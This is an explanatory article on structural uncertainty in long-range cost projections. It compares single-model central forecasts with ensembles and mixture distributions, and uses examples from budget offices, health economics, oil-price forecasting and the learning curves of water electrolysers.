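# Structural uncertainty in long-range cost projections: sets of models and single central forecasts

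## What long-range cost projections are and where their uncertainty comes from

A long-range cost projection estimates what a programme, technology or policy will cost over about ten years to a century, far longer than an ordinary budget covers. The forecaster starts from present costs, makes assumptions about what drives them (population, wages, prices, demand) and uses a model, which is a set of equations or rules, to calculate later costs.

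Budget offices produce the best-known projections. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes figures for the next ten years and for the longer term. According to CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its baseline shows what the budget would be if current laws generally stayed the same. Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), makes projections fifty years ahead. In the baseline of its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), health spending rises from 8% of GDP in 2030-31 to 13% in 2075-76.

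Health agencies need projections to decide which treatments to pay for. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012) note in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models* that these decisions commonly rest on computer predictions of mean costs and health effects. Trials alone cannot supply these predictions, because costs and benefits run over a patient's lifetime and trials typically cover five years or less, as Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009) point out in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*. Energy modellers also make long-range projections. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices up to 2020, to aid policy planning.

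A health agency acts on the estimate it receives, and rejects a treatment that costs too much for the health it brings. The OBR instead asks readers to treat its figures as illustrations of future pressure and of the correction that governments will eventually have to make. It does not expect the figures to come true, because almost all its scenarios end with the public finances on a path that no government could sustain.

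### Four sources of uncertainty

A household that wants to know what it will pay each year to heat its house, thirty years from now, has the budget office's problem on a small scale. Suppose that the bill was £1,000 ten years ago and is £1,500 today. The uncertainty about the future bill has four sources:

- Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose form the forecaster takes as given. The household may assume that the bill grows by a fixed percentage each year and still not know whether that percentage is 3.5 or 4.8.
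- Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which equations, causal links or categories the model should have. The bill may grow by a fixed sum each year instead of a fixed percentage. It may follow the price of gas, which can also fall. The model may need a separate category for replacing the boiler.
- Scenario uncertainty concerns what people will choose to do. The household may insulate the loft, and a future government may tax gas.
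- Chance variation would remain even if the household had settled everything else: a hard winter, or a boiler that fails in January.

Other fields divide uncertainty in much the same way. In *Climate nonlinearities*, Cael and colleagues (2022) separate the uncertainty in climate projections into parameters, structure and the natural variability of the climate, and describe the structural problem as "what equations do we use in the first place?" They write that parameters and natural variability are straightforward to characterise in principle, but that structure is harder, so modellers often ignore it.

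The choice of policy scenario alone can substantially change a projection of public spending or debt. The British state pension would cost about 9% of GDP by 2075-76 if governments keep the "triple lock", which raises it each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%, and about 7% if they link it to average earnings instead. For the United States, Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, compare two readings of "unchanged policy". Federal debt, now 99% of GDP, would reach 175% in 2056 under current law, and 211% if Congress, among other things, extends temporary tax provisions and maintains government services. Legislation also changes the baseline. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* gives a debt ratio of about 172% for 2055, compared with 156% in the previous year's projection, and attributes much of the change to policy.

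In practice, these sources of uncertainty overlap. In another OBR scenario, health spending rises only to about 9% of GDP because the cost pressures beyond ageing disappear. That could happen because technology raises hospital productivity, which concerns how health costs behave, or because governments persistently hold costs down, which is a policy choice. Parameter and structural uncertainty also overlap. A modeller who does not know whether a treatment affects later death rates can include the effect as a number that might be zero, or leave it out. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a structural question for the practical reason that a large model with too little data predicts worse.

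### Why structure matters more at longer range

Two models of the heating bill can both give £1,000 for ten years ago and £1,500 for today, even though the bill rises by £50 a year in one and by about 4.1% a year in the other. Over those ten years the models never differ by more than about £25, a gap that one mild winter would hide, but their projections move much further apart in later years.

| Years from now | Bill rises by £50 a year | Bill rises by about 4.1% a year |
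|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,550 | £1,562 |
| 10 | £2,000 | £2,250 |
| 30 | £3,000 | £5,063 |
| 40 | £3,500 | £7,594 |

The choice of model hardly affects the forecast of next year's bill, but it more than doubles the forecast at forty years. Varying the growth rate within one model doesn't capture this difference. A household that uses only the percentage model, with growth rates from 3.5% to 4.8%, gets a thirty-year range of roughly £4,200 to £6,100, well above the other model's £3,000. Energy forecasters make a similar choice when they decide whether a technology becomes cheaper over time or with cumulative production, as in an experience curve.

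In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) used the data engineers had on the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986 to estimate how likely the rubber seals in the booster rockets were to erode at the forecast launch temperature of 31°F. There had been 23 earlier flights, none of them colder than 53°F. Draper fitted six models, including one that gave temperature no effect, which the data all but ruled out. The curves of the other five practically coincided over the temperature range of past flights, but at 31°F their mean probabilities of erosion in a given joint ranged from 0.54 to 0.97.

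More data of the same sort would not necessarily have settled the choice of model. Draper points out that ten yes-or-no observations already allow a space of possible models with more than 1,000 dimensions. This space grows exponentially with the number of observations, much faster than the evidence for choosing among the models.

Health economists extrapolate over time rather than temperature. Jackson and colleagues re-examined a comparison of open surgery and a newer method, endovascular repair, for an aneurysm (a swollen artery) in the abdomen. The trial had followed patients for three years on average, but the model covered the remaining lifetime of 74-year-old men. Under the standard assumptions, the newer method had a 0.011 probability of being worth its cost if a year of life in full health was valued at £20,000. When they removed three assumed differences in death rates, the probability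 rose to 0.52. One of those differences, a nearly sixfold higher rate of later death from the aneurysm itself, was based on six deaths in one arm of the trial and one in the other.

All four kinds of uncertainty grow with the horizon, but structural uncertainty may grow faster than the rest. Cael and colleagues compared it with parameter uncertainty in six versions of a simple one-equation climate model. They divided the extra spread from using several structures by the spread of the best-supported structure alone, so a ratio of 2.0 means that the full set of models spread three times as widely as the best one. For global temperature, the ratio rose from 2.0 in 2100 to 2.7 in 2300 under a middling emissions path, and from 2.3 to 4.1 under a higher one. The structural spread was this large even though the best model had 45% of the probability, well ahead of the others. The exact ratios apply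 only to these six models, and Cael and colleagues suspect that their best model wrongly accounts for a temporary pattern in recent warming, but the increase over time agrees with the heating bill example.

### Central forecasts and ensembles

Most users of a projection see only its central forecast, a single published figure that represents the whole projection. This figure may be the mean, the median or the most likely value. The three are the same if possible costs are spread evenly on both sides of the middle, but the spread is usually uneven. Costs cannot fall below zero but can overrun to several times the estimate, so their distribution has a long upper tail that pulls the mean upwards.

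In Draper's distribution for the 1986 price of oil, as seen from 1980, the most likely value is about $37 a barrel, the median is $39 and the mean is $46. Much of the difference comes from two scenarios in which the oil-exporting countries of OPEC suddenly lose production capacity. Draper gave each scenario a probability of only 4%, but their average prices are $82 and $121. A government budgeting for many such purchases would want the mean, since means add up to the expected total. The price had a better than even chance of exceeding the most likely value, even though that value sounds like the natural "best guess".

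Forecasters can also get the central figure wrong without noticing. In a nonlinear model, the cost at the average inputs differs from the average cost, as Jackson and colleagues point out for health models. If the heating bill is equally likely to grow at 2% or 6% a year, its mean after thirty years is about £5,670, but using the average rate of 4% gives about £4,870. Forecasting the logarithm of a cost and then converting back introduces a similar bias. Chatfield (1998) reports in *Prediction Intervals* that forecasters rarely apply the available correction.

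An ensemble is a set of models with different structures, run on the same question. For example, the Energy Modeling Forum ran ten econometric models of the oil market under twelve scenarios each. Running one model with ten different values for a parameter, such as the growth rate, would not produce an ensemble, because every run would share the same structural assumptions.

### Choosing one model and ignoring the choice

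Most forecasters who have several candidate models pick one. They usually search for the structure that best fits the data, then calculate an interval around its forecast, such as a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In the 1990s, Draper and Chris Chatfield, two statisticians at the University of Bath, argued that such intervals are generally too narrow. Draper, Hodges and colleagues had already set out the problem in a 1987 research proposal, *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*.

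Someone who searches for a model does not know which model is right, yet the interval is calculated as if the chosen model were certainly right. It includes uncertainty about that model's parameters and chance variation, but no uncertainty about structure. Chatfield called this illogical. In the Challenger case, leaving out structural uncertainty narrowed the interval. The single model that earlier analysts had chosen gave a 90% interval of 0.5 to 1 for the probability of erosion. Using all six models, weighted by how well the data supported them, Draper obtained 0.33 to 1 and more than twice the variance, although the mean stayed at 0.88.

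Searching for a model causes a second problem, because the same data are used both to choose the model and to judge it. Draper cites a simulation by J. L. Adams, who applied 114 common model-building strategies to pure noise. A valid significance test on such data should give an average p-value of 0.5. Every strategy that used one of two standard methods of selecting variables gave an average below 0.01, which an analyst would normally read as strong evidence of a real relationship. *On overfitting and post-selection uncertainty assessments* (2017) explains part of the mechanism by showing that a selected model with superfluous variables also yields too small an estimate of the random error, which shortens the interval. Chatfield reports neural networks whose errors were typically about twice as large on new data as on the data used to fit them, with a higher ratio for the more complicated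 networks.

The oil forecast is the best-known example, although it did account for disagreement among models. Under the Energy Modeling Forum's reference scenario, the ten models' forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, with an implied 90% range of $27 to $51. Other institutions published similar forecasts, and governments and companies invested an estimated $500 billion based on them. The actual price was about $13. The range left out the other eleven scenarios, one of which resembled what happened, and the error of each individual forecast. When Draper added these, about 40% of the variance came from scenarios, 40% from models and 20% from the prediction error within each model and scenario. Chatfield remarks that analysts normally count only the last of the three.

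Draper chose the scenario probabilities and the size of the prediction error for his wider distribution after the outcome was known, although he reports that other scenario probabilities led to similar conclusions. Even with this hindsight, the outcome of $13 lies below the distribution's 1% point of $14. The case is good evidence that the narrow range was wrong, but much weaker evidence that ten models and twelve scenarios were enough. Draper accepts that no set of models protects against something wholly unexpected, and that nobody can say how much probability to reserve for "other" possibilities.

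Supporters of the argument acknowledge that it has a limit. In *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, Steel (2019) accepts that picking one model can be the right strategy when the question is which model is true and the true one is known to be among the candidates. Neither condition normally holds for a cost forecast. The practical objection is stronger, because intervals that honestly reflect the uncertainty can be so wide that a planner learns little from them except that the future is very uncertain. Despite his criticism, Chatfield generally preferred the simple single-model formula where one existed.

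Anyone who accepts the argument then has to decide how to include the disagreement between models in the cost estimate, and whether to publish one central figure, a range, or the results of every model. One way to include the disagreement is to weight the models and merge their results into a single mixture distribution, which requires a defensible source for the weights. If a report emphasises one scenario, warning readers not to treat it as a forecast may not be enough to convey the uncertainty. The Energy Modeling Forum gave this warning about its reference scenario, but its final report concentrated on that scenario, which in Draper's judgement still played down the uncertainty.

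## How different model structures give different costs from the same data

### Decline with time and decline with experience

Most forecasts of what a technology will cost start from one of two formulas. In the first, the cost falls by the same percentage every year:

C = C₀ × e^(−mt)

Here C₀ is the cost today, t is the number of years from now and m is the rate of decline. The formula is usually called the generalised Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. It applies well beyond computing, and *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used it to forecast the costs of 53 technologies.

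The second formula is the experience curve, or Wright's law. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that aircraft became cheaper to build as a factory built more of them. Cost in this formula depends on cumulative production, which is everything that manufacturers have made so far:

C = C₀ × (Z / Z₀)^(−w)

Z₀ is cumulative production today, Z is cumulative production at the future date, and w measures how strongly cost responds to cumulative production. Instead of w, forecasters usually quote a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls when cumulative production doubles. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives it as 1 − 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, so a product that costs 100 today will cost 80 after one doubling, 64 after two and about 51 after three. Learning rates typically lie between 5% and 25%, according to *Endogenous learning for green hydrogen in a sector-coupled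 energy model for Europe*, and small modular products such as solar panels tend to have higher rates than large plants.

The two formulas lead to different policies. Under Moore's law, costs fall over time regardless of how much is produced, while under Wright's law they fall only if someone produces more, so a subsidy for early buyers can make the product cheaper for later ones.

Past data rarely show which formula is right, because cumulative production tends to grow exponentially. If it grows at a constant rate g, then Z = Z₀ × e^(gt), and Wright's law becomes C = C₀ × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) confirmed it for 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* For solar panels, they estimated w at 0.380 and g at 0.318, which multiply to 0.1209. Estimating m directly from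 prices gave 0.1213. Either way, the price falls by about 11% a year.

Cumulative production smooths out the swings in yearly output that would help to separate the formulas, since one bad year hardly changes the total of all past years. In the magnesium data, the yearly growth of output had a standard deviation of 0.63 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.21 for cumulative output.

A forecaster could put both time and cumulative production into one formula and estimate the effect of each from the data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tried this on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. The combined formula fitted the past well but gave large and inconsistent errors on later data. They took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the extra term had fitted chance patterns in the earlier data. Moore's and Wright's laws, used separately, gave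 about equally accurate forecasts.

The two laws agree only while production keeps growing at its old rate. With the solar estimates, if cumulative production continues to grow by about 37% a year, both laws predict that the price in twenty years will be about 9% of today's. If that growth slows to 10% a year, Moore's law still gives 9%, but Wright's law gives 48%, more than five times as much.

The Second World War supplied better evidence on which law to believe, because armies ordered weapons to meet military needs rather than in response to falling prices. Output rose steeply and then dropped. At Ford, monthly production of one model of armoured car peaked in September 1943 and fell sharply by the following spring, yet labour hours per car kept declining. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, analysed three sets of American wartime data. A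 time trend accounted for 33% of the decline in labour per unit, 60% of the decline in the unit costs of more than 500 products, and 54% of the decline in contract prices. They attribute the rest mainly to experience.

These results favour a formula with both terms, though not in every test. In the test that allowed each category of contract prices its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience disappeared, with a wide margin of error. Wartime factories also mass-produced largely fixed designs, whereas makers of a new technology keep changing theirs.

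### Two answers from one formula

A forecaster using Wright's law still has to decide which production counts as experience. Suppose manufacturers have installed 10 gigawatts (GW) each of two variants of a machine, A and B. Both cost 100, and the learning rate is 20%. Buyers then choose only A, and its total grows to 150 GW.

If A and B share their learning, their combined total doubles three times, from 20 GW to 160 GW, and the cost of each variant falls to about 51. If each variant benefits only from its own production, A goes through 3.9 doublings and its cost falls to about 42, while B's cost stays at 100.

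The two forecasts for B differ by a factor of almost two, although they use the same starting costs, production figures and learning rate. As with the heating bill, varying the rate within one model doesn't remove the difference. In the shared model, rates from 15% to 25% put B between 42 and 61. Only a rate of zero would keep B at 100, and then A wouldn't get cheaper either.

Separate learning makes A cheaper because A's cumulative production starts from a smaller base. Going from 10 GW to 150 GW takes more doublings than going from 20 GW to 160 GW, even though both add 140 GW.

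### Water electrolysis

Electrolysers use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and governments hope that they will become cheap enough to replace hydrogen from natural gas. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, a preprint from April, forecast their cost under several learning structures. They divide the cost of a plant into three components:

- the stack, the part that splits the water;
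- the balance of plant, which is supporting equipment such as compressors and tanks;
- engineering, procurement and construction, which includes design, permits and work on site.

The second and third components make up most of the capital cost, but the stack shows the effect of model structure most clearly. The two main types are alkaline stacks, which use fairly cheap materials such as nickel, and proton exchange membrane (PEM) stacks, which need platinum and iridium. Western and Chinese manufacturers make both, so there are four variants. In Atouife and Jenkins's first structure, all four share one experience curve. In the second, alkaline and PEM stacks have separate curves, and in the third, each variant has its own.

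In the scenario used with these structures, the world's installed capacity reaches 60 to 140 GW, split evenly among the four variants. The learning rate is 20%, with 15% and 25% as alternatives. The shared curve starts from about 24 GW, almost all of it alkaline equipment in the chlor-alkali industry, which makes chlorine. A separate PEM curve starts from about 1 GW.

The table below applies Wright's law to these rounded starting points, for a PEM stack that initially costs $600 per kilowatt. In the separate case, PEM accounts for half of the world total, or 30 to 70 GW.

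| Learning rate | Shared curve, 60 GW | Shared curve, 140 GW | Separate PEM curve, 60 GW | Separate PEM curve, 140 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $480 | $400 | $270 | $220 |
| 20% | $450 | $340 | $200 | $150 |
| 25% | $410 | $290 | $150 | $100 |

Even the most expensive result with a separate curve is below the cheapest with a shared one. The ranking of the technologies also changes. Atouife and Jenkins report that PEM stacks remain more expensive than Western alkaline ones throughout the scenario if learning is shared, but eventually become cheaper if it is separate.

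The structures differ even more in how much deployment a cost target requires. To bring PEM stacks from $600 to $300 per kilowatt, buyers would have to spend about $60 billion under shared learning, compared with about $3 billion and 9 GW under separate learning. A target of $100, roughly what Chinese alkaline stacks cost now, would take more than $890 billion and 6,180 GW under shared learning, compared with $41 billion and 287 GW under separate learning. By 2024, developers had announced projects totalling 520 GW, but only 20 GW had reached a final investment decision, so the $100 target looks demanding under separate learning and out of reach under shared learning.

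The gap is a factor of about twenty for both targets, close to the ratio between the two starting points. The disagreement is thus about whether manufacturers have learned anything about PEM stacks from decades of making chlorine with alkaline equipment. Atouife and Jenkins expect only partial spillover because the materials, factories and suppliers differ.

Two of Atouife and Jenkins's assumptions probably widen the gap. First, the even split gives PEM half of all capacity, although almost all of today's capacity is alkaline. If buyers kept choosing alkaline stacks, PEM would be in the position of variant B and would hardly get cheaper under separate learning. Second, they use the same learning rate for every structure. A forecaster with a long price history would estimate a separate rate for each. The same past fall in price implies a lower learning rate when spread over many doublings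 of a small base than over a few doublings of a large one, so the forecasts would move closer together. PEM stacks have too short a history for this, and Atouife and Jenkins use rates typical of other mass-produced modular technologies.

For the other two components, the main structural choice is whether experience in one region lowers costs in others. Building costs depend on local wages, permits and contractors, which suggests that each region has to gain its own experience. But international firms can carry designs between countries, and some suppliers sell standardised packages that need little adaptation. Atouife and Jenkins therefore compare fully local learning, fully global learning and a hybrid in which learning is global only for the balance of plant. They use a learning rate of 10% and a 2030 capacity forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF, with 10 GW in the United States,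 36 GW in Europe, 27 GW in China and 25 GW elsewhere.

In the United States, costs under local and global learning differ by about $215 per kilowatt. In China, where these costs are already low, the difference is negligible. To bring the two components down to $1,000 per kilowatt under local learning, the United States would have to install about 54 GW itself, for $64 billion. Under global learning, the world would have to install about 189 GW, for $224 billion, but the United States would benefit regardless of how much of that capacity it built.

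These differences also affect the price of hydrogen. For a plant that runs half the time, the choice of stack structure changes the cost by about $0.34 per kilogram with PEM stacks, but by only $0.05 with Chinese alkaline ones. The choice between local and global learning changes it by another $0.41 in the United States. Together, the two choices can change the cost by about $0.75 per kilogram, while American hydrogen from natural gas often costs around $1 in total. Atouife and Jenkins don't say how likely each structure is. They recommend running several and provide an online tool to do so.

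### Listing the candidate structures

A forecaster with a new cost problem can look for candidate structures in six steps, preferably before fitting any model to the data.

1. Write down several functional forms. Besides time, cumulative production and a mix of both, Nagy and colleagues tested annual production, which represents economies of scale. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes models that treat research as a separate source of learning, and cautions that experience curves hold only for technologies already on the market. Before that, costs may even rise. The list should also include a form with no trend, since the price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has fluctuated for 150 years without a lasting rise or fall.

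2. Set the boundaries: which costs belong in which category, and what counts as past production. A single curve for a whole electrolyser plant would merge the stack with construction work that probably gets cheaper more slowly. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies learning only to selected items, such as magnets and power supplies, and draws the learning rate at random from a distribution based on past data, which covers parameter uncertainty only.

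3. Decide how far experience spills over between variants, firms and countries. Partial spillovers are often more plausible than all or nothing. In the example of A and B, if half of A's production counts as experience for B, and the reverse, B's cost falls to about 57. If only a tenth counts, it falls to about 77. Common suppliers, licensing agreements and engineers who change employers are all evidence of spillovers.

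4. Look for cost floors. Both standard formulas let costs fall towards zero, which is impossible for a product made of expensive materials. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) therefore splits the cost of each battery material into the price of its minerals, which can go up or down, and a remainder that follows an experience curve. If 30 of an initial cost of 100 is a fixed floor and the learning rate is 20%, three doublings bring the cost to 66 instead of 51. After ten doublings it is 38 instead of 11.

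5. Trace the feedbacks. Lower costs raise sales, and higher sales add experience, so a model that takes future production as given may miss part of the change. The same loop distorts estimates from past data, because some of the link between production and cost arises when buyers respond to lower prices. The economist William Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, shows that estimated learning rates are generally too high as a result of the difficulty of separating learning from other technical progress. A model that searches for the cheapest energy system will then favour the technologies with the most exaggerated rates.

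6. Ask what could break the trend. Costs rose with experience for American and French nuclear reactors and for the Lockheed TriStar airliner, according to a National Academies workshop summary. Reactors in South Korea, by contrast, seem to have become cheaper as local builders gained experience, so an apparent break may also be a sign that the boundaries are wrong. A break can affect the structure itself: export controls on factory equipment, for example, could turn shared learning into separate learning halfway through a projection.

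Two options at each step produce 64 models. To shorten the list, the forecaster can start from one model, change one feature at a time and drop the changes that hardly affect the result. For Chinese building costs, for example, switching between local and global learning makes little difference. But some features matter only in combination. A cost floor of 30 makes little difference to a technology whose production will double once, but it more than triples the projected cost of one whose production will double ten times.

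## Turning several models into one distribution of costs

A forecaster who has settled on a few candidate structures still has to turn them into one estimate. Averaging their central figures gives a single number and loses the disagreement. A mixture distribution keeps it. If p₁(y) is the probability density that model 1 gives to a cost of y, and w₁ is that model's weight, the mixture of n models is

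p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + … + wₙpₙ(y)

The weights add up to 1 and may come from data, past accuracy or judgement.

Suppose that something costs 100 today and that a forecaster wants its cost in twenty years. Three models seem defensible:

- In model A, the cost falls continuously by 7% a year, to 100 × e^(−1.4) = 24.7.
- Model B is an experience curve with a learning rate of 20%. Cumulative production doubles three times, so the cost falls to 100 × 0.8³ = 51.2.
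- In model C, the cost rises continuously by 1% a year, to 100 × e^(0.2) = 122.1.

The forecaster gives A and B a weight of 0.4 each and C a weight of 0.2.

### Drawing a model, then its parameters

Realistic cost models are usually too complicated to combine by hand, so forecasters build the mixture by simulation. The method is called nested Monte Carlo because forecasters draw a model at random and then, within that draw, randomly draw the model's parameters.

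1. Draw a model according to its weight. A random number between 0 and 1 selects A if it is below 0.4, B if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and C if it is higher.
2. Draw that model's parameters from their own distributions. For A, the parameter is the rate of decline, which might have a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of one percentage point.
3. Run the model with these parameters and record the cost.
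4. Repeat thousands of times and pool the recorded costs.

If the first random number is 0.31, it selects A, and a randomly drawn decline of 7.8% a year gives a cost of 21.0. If the next is 0.66, it selects B, and a learning rate of 17% gives 57.2. A third number of 0.91 selects C, and cost growth of 0.4% a year gives 108.3. After 10,000 runs, the pool holds about 4,000 costs from A, 4,000 from B and 2,000 from C. The forecaster can calculate the mean, any percentile, or the chance of exceeding a budget from the pool.

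Instead of drawing a model at random in the first step, an analyst can give each model a fixed share of the runs. In their aneurysm study, Jackson and colleagues merged 5,000 runs, with the number from each model proportional to its weight. Draper did the same with 100,000 runs for the oil price, divided among 120 combinations of model and scenario. Fixed shares remove the chance variation in how often each model is used. This variation is modest in the example with A, B and C, where the mean of 10,000 runs with random draws has a standard error of about 0.4.

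When a projection adds up costs over several years, each run must keep the model drawn at its start for every year. If the forecaster draws a new model each year, high and low models cancel out within the run, and most of the structural uncertainty disappears from the total. If the models disagreed about each of ten yearly bills as much as they do in this example, the structural standard deviation of the average bill would be about 36 with one model per run, but only 11 with a new model each year.

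The method also requires models that run quickly. The most complex climate models are too slow for researchers to fully explore the parameters of even one model, which is one reason Cael and colleagues used a one-equation model.

### Splitting the variance

The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the models' means:

μ = Σ wᵢμᵢ

Its variance has two parts, by a rule known as the law of total variance:

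σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The variance of the combined distribution has two parts. The within-model variance is the average of the models' own variances, and the between-model variance measures how far the models' means lie from the overall mean. Draper calls this split a "model uncertainty audit". An analyst who selects one model sets the between-model variance to zero.

Suppose that the standard deviation of each model's results is 20% of its mean. The example then works out as follows.

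| Model | Weight | Mean | Standard deviation | Contribution to the mean | Contribution to within-model variance | Contribution to between-model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 24.7 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 362.7 |
| B | 0.4 | 51.2 | 10.2 | 20.5 | 41.9 | 5.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 122.1 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 119.3 | 907.7 |
| Mixture | 1.0 | 54.8 | 38.0 | 54.8 | 171.0 | 1,275.5 |

Differences between the models account for about 1,275 of a total variance of about 1,446, or 88%. Research that determined every parameter exactly, without helping to choose between the models, would remove only the other 12%. Model C has a fifth of the weight but contributes more to the mean than either of the others and accounts for 71% of the between-model variance. The result therefore depends heavily on whether C should be included and how much weight it gets.

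Using only Model B, whose forecast lies in the middle, gives a much narrower range of costs than using the mixture. If B's results follow a normal distribution, its 90% interval runs from 34 to 68, while the mixture's runs from 19 to 139. B's interval excludes the means of both A and C, and it has a probability of only 37% under the mixture.

The share of uncertainty due to structure varies between cost forecasts. Here it would drop from 88% to 54% if each model's standard deviation were 50% of its mean. Structure can also matter for one output of a set of models and hardly at all for another. In Jackson and colleagues' eight models of aneurysm surgery, estimates of the newer method's extra lifetime cost ranged from £3,710 to £4,210, a small gap compared with the uncertainty within each model. The averaged 95% interval, £2,560 to £5,420, was about as wide as those of the single models. The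 eight models' estimates of health benefits differed much more.

A mixture can be narrower than one of its components. The statistician John Tukey pointed out in the discussion of Draper's paper that if two models have the same mean but different variances, the variance of their mixture lies between the two.

### Several peaks

When models disagree strongly, their mixture has several peaks. In the example, where each model's distribution is normal, the mixture peaks near 25, 51 and 122 and has low density around 37 and 82. The most likely value is about 25, the median is 44 and the mean is 54.8, so publishing the mean instead of the most likely value more than doubles the forecast.

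None of the three models has a mean of 54.8, although B's is close. If the forecaster drops B and keeps A and C in the same proportions, their weights become two-thirds and one-third. The combined mean rises only slightly, to 57.2, but it now lies between the peaks of A and C. The chance that the actual cost falls within 10 of this mean is about 0.4%, so a reader who takes it as the likely cost of a single purchase will almost certainly be wrong.

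Some forecasters avoid multiple peaks by averaging the distributions differently. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (2026) describes two common methods, the mixture (also called a linear opinion pool) and quantile averaging. Quantile averaging averages the models' 5% points, then their 10% points, and so on. Both methods give the same mean, but quantile averaging discards the differences between the models' means. For A, B and C it produces a single normal distribution with a mean of 54.8 and a standard deviation of 11, instead of the mixture's 38. Its 90% interval is 37 to 73, which again excludes the means of A and C.

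Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend choosing between the methods based on why the models' predictions differ. Quantile averaging makes sense if the models are noisy estimates of the same distribution, so that their differences resemble sampling error. The mixture makes sense if they represent different possible futures. Rival cost structures usually fit the second description, because a model with falling costs and one with rising costs are not estimating the same distribution.

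A mixture of different distributions will be too wide if the individual distributions are well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall inside their intervals as often as they should. Howerton and colleagues note that the extra width can improve the forecast when the individual models are overconfident, as long-range cost models often are.

### Why average inputs do not give the average cost

Running a non-linear model once with every input at its average is faster than simulation but gives the wrong mean, as with the heating bill. Suppose the rate of decline in model A is equally likely to be 4% or 10%. The cost after twenty years is then either 44.9 or 13.5, and the average is 29.2. A single run at the average rate of 7% gives 24.7.

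The slow decline adds 20.3 to the single-run cost, while the fast decline subtracts only 11.1, because a cost that has already fallen a long way has less room to fall further. Cost plotted against the rate of decline is a convex curve, one that bends upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the outputs of a convex curve is at least as high as the output at the average input, which is why the single run is too low here. If the curve bent downwards, the single run would be too high.

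The error grows with the horizon. If the annual rate has a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the true mean after t years is e^(s²t²/2) times the single run. With a standard deviation of one percentage point, the mean is about 2% above the single run after twenty years and about 8% above it after forty. With three percentage points, the mean is 20% above the single run after twenty years and about twice as high after forty.

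Averaging the structures into one model causes the same problem. Model B's path is equivalent to a steady decline of about 3.3% a year. The weighted average of the three models' rates is a decline of 3.9% a year, which gives a cost of 45.5. That is 17% below the mixture's mean of 54.8, although both use the same models and weights.

*Deterministic and Probabilistic Analysis of a Simple Markov Model* (Thom, 2022) reports on a British assessment of rivaroxaban, a drug for artery disease. The cost per year of life in full health was £16,602 when the analysts used average inputs but £8,138 when they simulated the uncertainty. This figure is a ratio of extra costs to extra benefits, and ratios are especially sensitive to this choice.

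Thom also compared the two methods in 10,000 invented scenarios for a simple model of two treatments. The paper originally reported frequent reversals in scenarios where neither treatment was both cheaper and better. Thom's correction of March 2022 traced most of them to a coding error that counted the treatment's cost in every six-month period instead of only the first. The reversal rates fell from 55% and 94%, depending on which treatment the simulation favoured, to about 2% and 6%. Average net benefit was almost identical, at £6,022 and £6,029. So the shortcut is often harmless in a model that covers only five years, but it is much less safe in a forty-year projection with uncertain growth rates.

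### Making structure a parameter

A list of models can leave out the possibilities between them. In the earlier example of two machine variants, the variant that nobody bought cost 51 with shared learning and 100 with separate learning. The forecaster can replace these two models with a larger one that has a spillover parameter, the share of the popular variant's production that counts as experience for the other. The larger model reproduces separate learning when the parameter is zero and shared learning when it is one.

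A forecaster who gives the two models equal weight gets a mean cost of about 76 for the unpopular variant, while one who regards every spillover share from zero to one as equally likely gets about 61. Both could describe themselves as undecided, but the first puts all the probability on the two extremes and so rules out partial spillover. Even a small spillover lowers the cost considerably, so including the intermediate shares lowers the mean.

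Draper prefers the larger model where one can be built. His example is the speed of light, for which physicists adopted a new value every twenty years or so that lay outside the error bounds of the old one. This implied that the experiments had biases as well as random errors. A larger model gives each experiment its own bias and contains the old model as the special case in which every bias is zero. The data then help to estimate the typical size of the biases.

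Health economists can use the same approach to decide which categories a model needs. Thom, Jackson and colleagues (2017), in *Using Parameter Constraints to Choose State Structures in Cost-Effectiveness Modelling*, considered whether to treat similar stages of a disease as one state or several. Merging states changes the data the model is fitted to, so the usual measures of fit are not valid for comparing the two versions. They therefore kept all the states and expressed a merger as a constraint that patients in both states have the same chances of moving to other states, the same costs and the same quality of life. Each constraint can then be tested separately.

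Thom and colleagues applied this to a model of antidepressant treatment with four states, from well to severely depressed. With all four states, the best policy was to treat everyone who scored above 2 on a standard depression scale, which was worth £223 per patient compared with no treatment. When they merged the three depressed states, the same policy lost £306 per patient, and no treatment became the best choice. But when they merged only the probabilities of moving between states and kept separate costs and quality of life, the policy gained £225. The reversal came from applying one average cost to both mild and severe depression. Comparing only the original model with the fully merged one would not have located the problem.

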